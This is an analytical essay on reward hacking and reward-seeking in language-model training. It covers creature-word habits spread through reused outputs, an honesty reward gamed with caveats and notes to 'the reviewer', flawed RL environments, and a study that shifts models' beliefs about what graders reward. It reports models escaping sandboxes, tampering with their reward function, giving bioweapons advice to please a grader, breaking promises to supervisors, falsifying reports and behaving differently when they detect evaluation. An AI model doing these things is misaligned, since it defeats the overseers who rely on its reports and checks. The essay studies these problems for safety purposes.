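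Later training could then spread the habit further. Developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. As in the self-rewarding loops described earlier, a model's outputs become training data, but here the reused answers can pass a habit to a new model even if that model never trains on the original reward.

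In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress the mentions.

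OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal" and doesn't say that an AI judge produced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) goes further in its account of the case, calling the grader a "reward model". An AI judge is the most likely source, because a simple program could hardly score playfulness, but this is an inference. We also don't know whether the grader saw the written instructions or had learned what "nerdy" means from examples.

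If a judge was applying the instructions, its reading was not obviously wrong. A goblin metaphor is a playful use of language, and OpenAI acknowledges that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. The problem appears only when thousands of answers make the same joke, which a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect. The simpler monitor that Wang and colleagues tried failed for the same reason, because it read training steps separately. A judge could in principle receive a sample of the policy's recent answers along with the new one and mark down repetition. But the written standard would have to require variety, and Nerdy's published instructions, which OpenAI quotes with some cuts, do not.

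### An honesty reward that paid for caveats

Anthropic found a comparable problem during training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in reinforcement learning, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in some tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

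The caveats are the closest any of these reports comes to a policy exploiting a written principle. Honesty requires admitting doubt, so a grader has good reason to credit a caveat. Suppose a judge takes off 1 point for each false claim stated flatly and 0.05 for each needless caveat. If a claim has probability *q* of being false, a caveat avoids losing *q* points on average and loses 0.05(1 − *q*). Hedging then raises the expected score whenever *q* is above about 4.8%, so a policy with a 90% chance of being right on each claim does best by hedging all of them. If the judge doesn't penalise needless caveats, hedging raises the expected score for any claim that might be false. The medical policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues had a similar incentive, and its safety disclaimers became much more common.

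In its main text, Anthropic describes the honesty reward only by its purpose, so it is again an inference that an AI judge gave it. Staff seem to have recognised the cause from the answers. The account gives no figures for how often the caveats appeared or how much reward they earned.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the habit of adding caveats, along with whatever else the policy learned about earning that reward. A penalty for caveats would instead teach the policy what the new grader marks down, and the policy might switch to the nearest substitute, perhaps vaguer claims that need no caveat. But returning to a checkpoint is practical only if somebody notices the problem early, since three days of training are much easier to repeat than three months.

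### Flawed environments

Much of what developers report as reward hacking does not involve reading a principle. In reinforcement learning, an *environment* consists of a task, the tools and files the model may use, and the grader that scores the result. Many environments contain mistakes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes that developers made across 114 sets of environments during a single training run. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the correct solution in the project's version history, where the model could look it up, and a third included problems with no problem statement.

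By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than its review system could check them. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

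These faults are easier to fix than a misreading. Anyone can confirm that a developer has removed the solution from the version history, but no comparable check exists for whether a grader now interprets "honest" correctly. The two problems may still be connected, because a policy that earns rewards by cheating in one environment might become more likely to try to please the grader everywhere.

Anthropic tested something close to this by training an Opus-class model, one of its larger types, on 80 real environments with faults of this kind. Models had reward-hacked some of them in earlier runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. In tests where another language model simulated the results of its actions, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons.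 The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

This is the only one of Anthropic's accounts that includes a deliberate comparison, and it is good evidence that the extra training caused the misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which flawed environments are a minority. Anthropic also doesn't break down the 80 environments by type of grader, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an AI judge's misreading has the same effect as a leaked answer.

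### Aiming at the grader

A model that writes for "the reviewer" may be acting on what it thinks its grader wants rather than repeating a bad habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking if training has strengthened whatever it did when it scored well.

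Suppose two policies have both learned to write bare lists for the hospital report. One has learned the naming judge's misreading and now treats a list as a summary. The other writes lists because it predicts that the grader will count names. Their answers are identical in training, but the two policies should respond differently when something changes.

| What changes | Policy that absorbed the misreading | Policy that aims at the grader |
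|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now wants explanations | Keeps writing lists until further training | Switches to explanations |
| It recognises an audit that rewards explanations | Writes lists, and the auditor sees the fault | Writes explanations and passes |
| It concludes that nobody is grading | Keeps writing lists | Hard to predict |

The second policy is harder to audit, because it might give a reference judge only the answers it predicts that judge will score highly. Correcting the training judge would also seem to work immediately, although only the policy's prediction of what the grader rewards would have changed.

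Telling the two apart requires changing what the model takes the grader to want. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, in which the preference appeared as a fact:

1. They wrote about 4,600 documents describing a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader favours one style, such as double quotation marks, and a matching set in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite.
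2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often each used the style. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

The documents describe only what the authorities reward, so a model can't pick up the style by imitating an AI in the text. They include a second authority because early trials without one failed. In one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

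The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3. That training focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI released. On average over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints leaned more toward the grader's preference than the early ones did, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, leadership or European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

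A further test looked at honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column uses the published rates to compare the odds of breaking it under the two sets of documents.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
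|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents. The documents instead changed how often it kept its word, which rose or fell with what it thought the grader rewarded. When it interpreted the grader as rewarding honesty, it kept its word 91% of the time. A developer who saw only that result would have called the model honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

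Højmark and colleagues checked whether the growth over training could be explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found neither explanation adequate. But all the evidence for this growth comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The grader in the documents is also an automated code grader, not a judge applying written principles. A model might form much vaguer ideas about a judge that interprets the word "playful" than about a program that runs tests.

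They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on unit tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which supports the idea that cheating in flawed environments teaches models something more general about pleasing graders.

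In tests designed to bring out reasoning about the grader, the two o3 checkpoints wrote such reasoning in 30 to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated early in training about what a hypothetical grader would check. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Checking only the written reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

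The goblins look more like an absorbed habit, because they appeared in answers where the Nerdy reward never applied. The notes to "the reviewer" could come from a model that aims at its grader and suspects a reviewer is there, or from one that has learned a fixed habit of ending its code with a note. Anthropic describes the notes as an unwanted generalisation from tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer, which fits both explanations. Giving two copies of the model opposite ideas of what reviewers want, and seeing whether the notes change, would help show which is right.

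### Where a constitution enters training

Anthropic's original Constitutional AI used written principles directly in grading. Its more recent *Teaching Claude why* also uses the constitution in other ways. Anthropic lists three parts of the training: "constitutionally aligned documents", chat examples that show constitutional responses to difficult questions, and a diverse set of environments. The first two give the model material to learn from rather than scores. Environments would normally involve a grader, but the list doesn't identify one.

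In teaching from examples, a person or model interprets the principles earlier, when deciding which responses count as constitutional, and any misreading goes into the examples. If a judge does the selecting, it chooses from a fixed set of answers, as in the earlier case of picking the best of 16. The policy doesn't get hundreds of updates to move toward the judge's errors, so I expect a given misreading to cause less drift than in reinforcement learning, though these reports don't test this.

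OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Højmark and colleagues name it as an authority that they did not measure and that might influence a model more than the grader does. A test in which the spec's text conflicts with the grader's supposed preference would show which one a model follows. That would be closer to the problem of written principles than testing which quotation marks a model chooses.

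### What the Gray Swan rates measure

The AI security company Gray Swan published an outside comparison in December 2026, when it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases over 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

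These rates measure reward hacking, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes as exploiting loopholes to score well without genuinely completing a task. A model that completes every task but fills its answers with caveats or mentions of goblins could have a reward hacking rate of 0%. The rates also describe how finished models behave in a test, not what any judge rewarded during training.

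With 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. One failure in 25 single attempts would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran each scenario several times or gave partial marks. A rate of 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario that a model exploits every time. Recognising the test might also lower a rate, because a reward-seeking model that knows it is being tested for cheating has a reason not to cheat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". None of this could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it makes the low rates harder to interpret than the high ones.

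### Missing controls and unnamed judges

OpenAI's explanation for the goblins is persuasive because several kinds of evidence support it, but it lacks a control run. A direct test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often each model mentions creatures. Retiring the personality changed the instructions sent with users' requests but not the model's training, so it didn't test the reward's effect. The o3 study compares checkpoints within one run, so it can't fully separate the effect of the rewards from anything else that changed during the run. Anthropic compared its deliberately misaligned model with the version before training, but doesn't mention in its summary a model that had the same amount of training in sound environments.

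Developers can also report only the problems they find, and some are much easier to find than others. "Goblin" is a rare word that a text search can count, and employees found it funny enough to share. If a judge gradually came to read "harmful" as "controversial", the policy would refuse a few more legitimate requests in each of many subjects, and no single word would reveal the change. Even a deliberate search can miss problems. After disclosing three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic discovered in August that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

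Companies also choose what to publish. A developer that reports a rollback may have more reward hacking than one that reports nothing, or it may have better monitoring. The number of published cases is therefore very weak evidence of how common reading drift is, or of which company has more of it.

These accounts mostly leave out the graders. In the goblin and caveat cases, neither company says which model gave the reward, what written instructions it had, or whether it changed during training. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in the wording, the judge's reading of it, or the policy's learning. An outsider with the grader and a few hundred old answers could remove the goblins or the caveats, rescore the answers, and measure how much each had affected the score.
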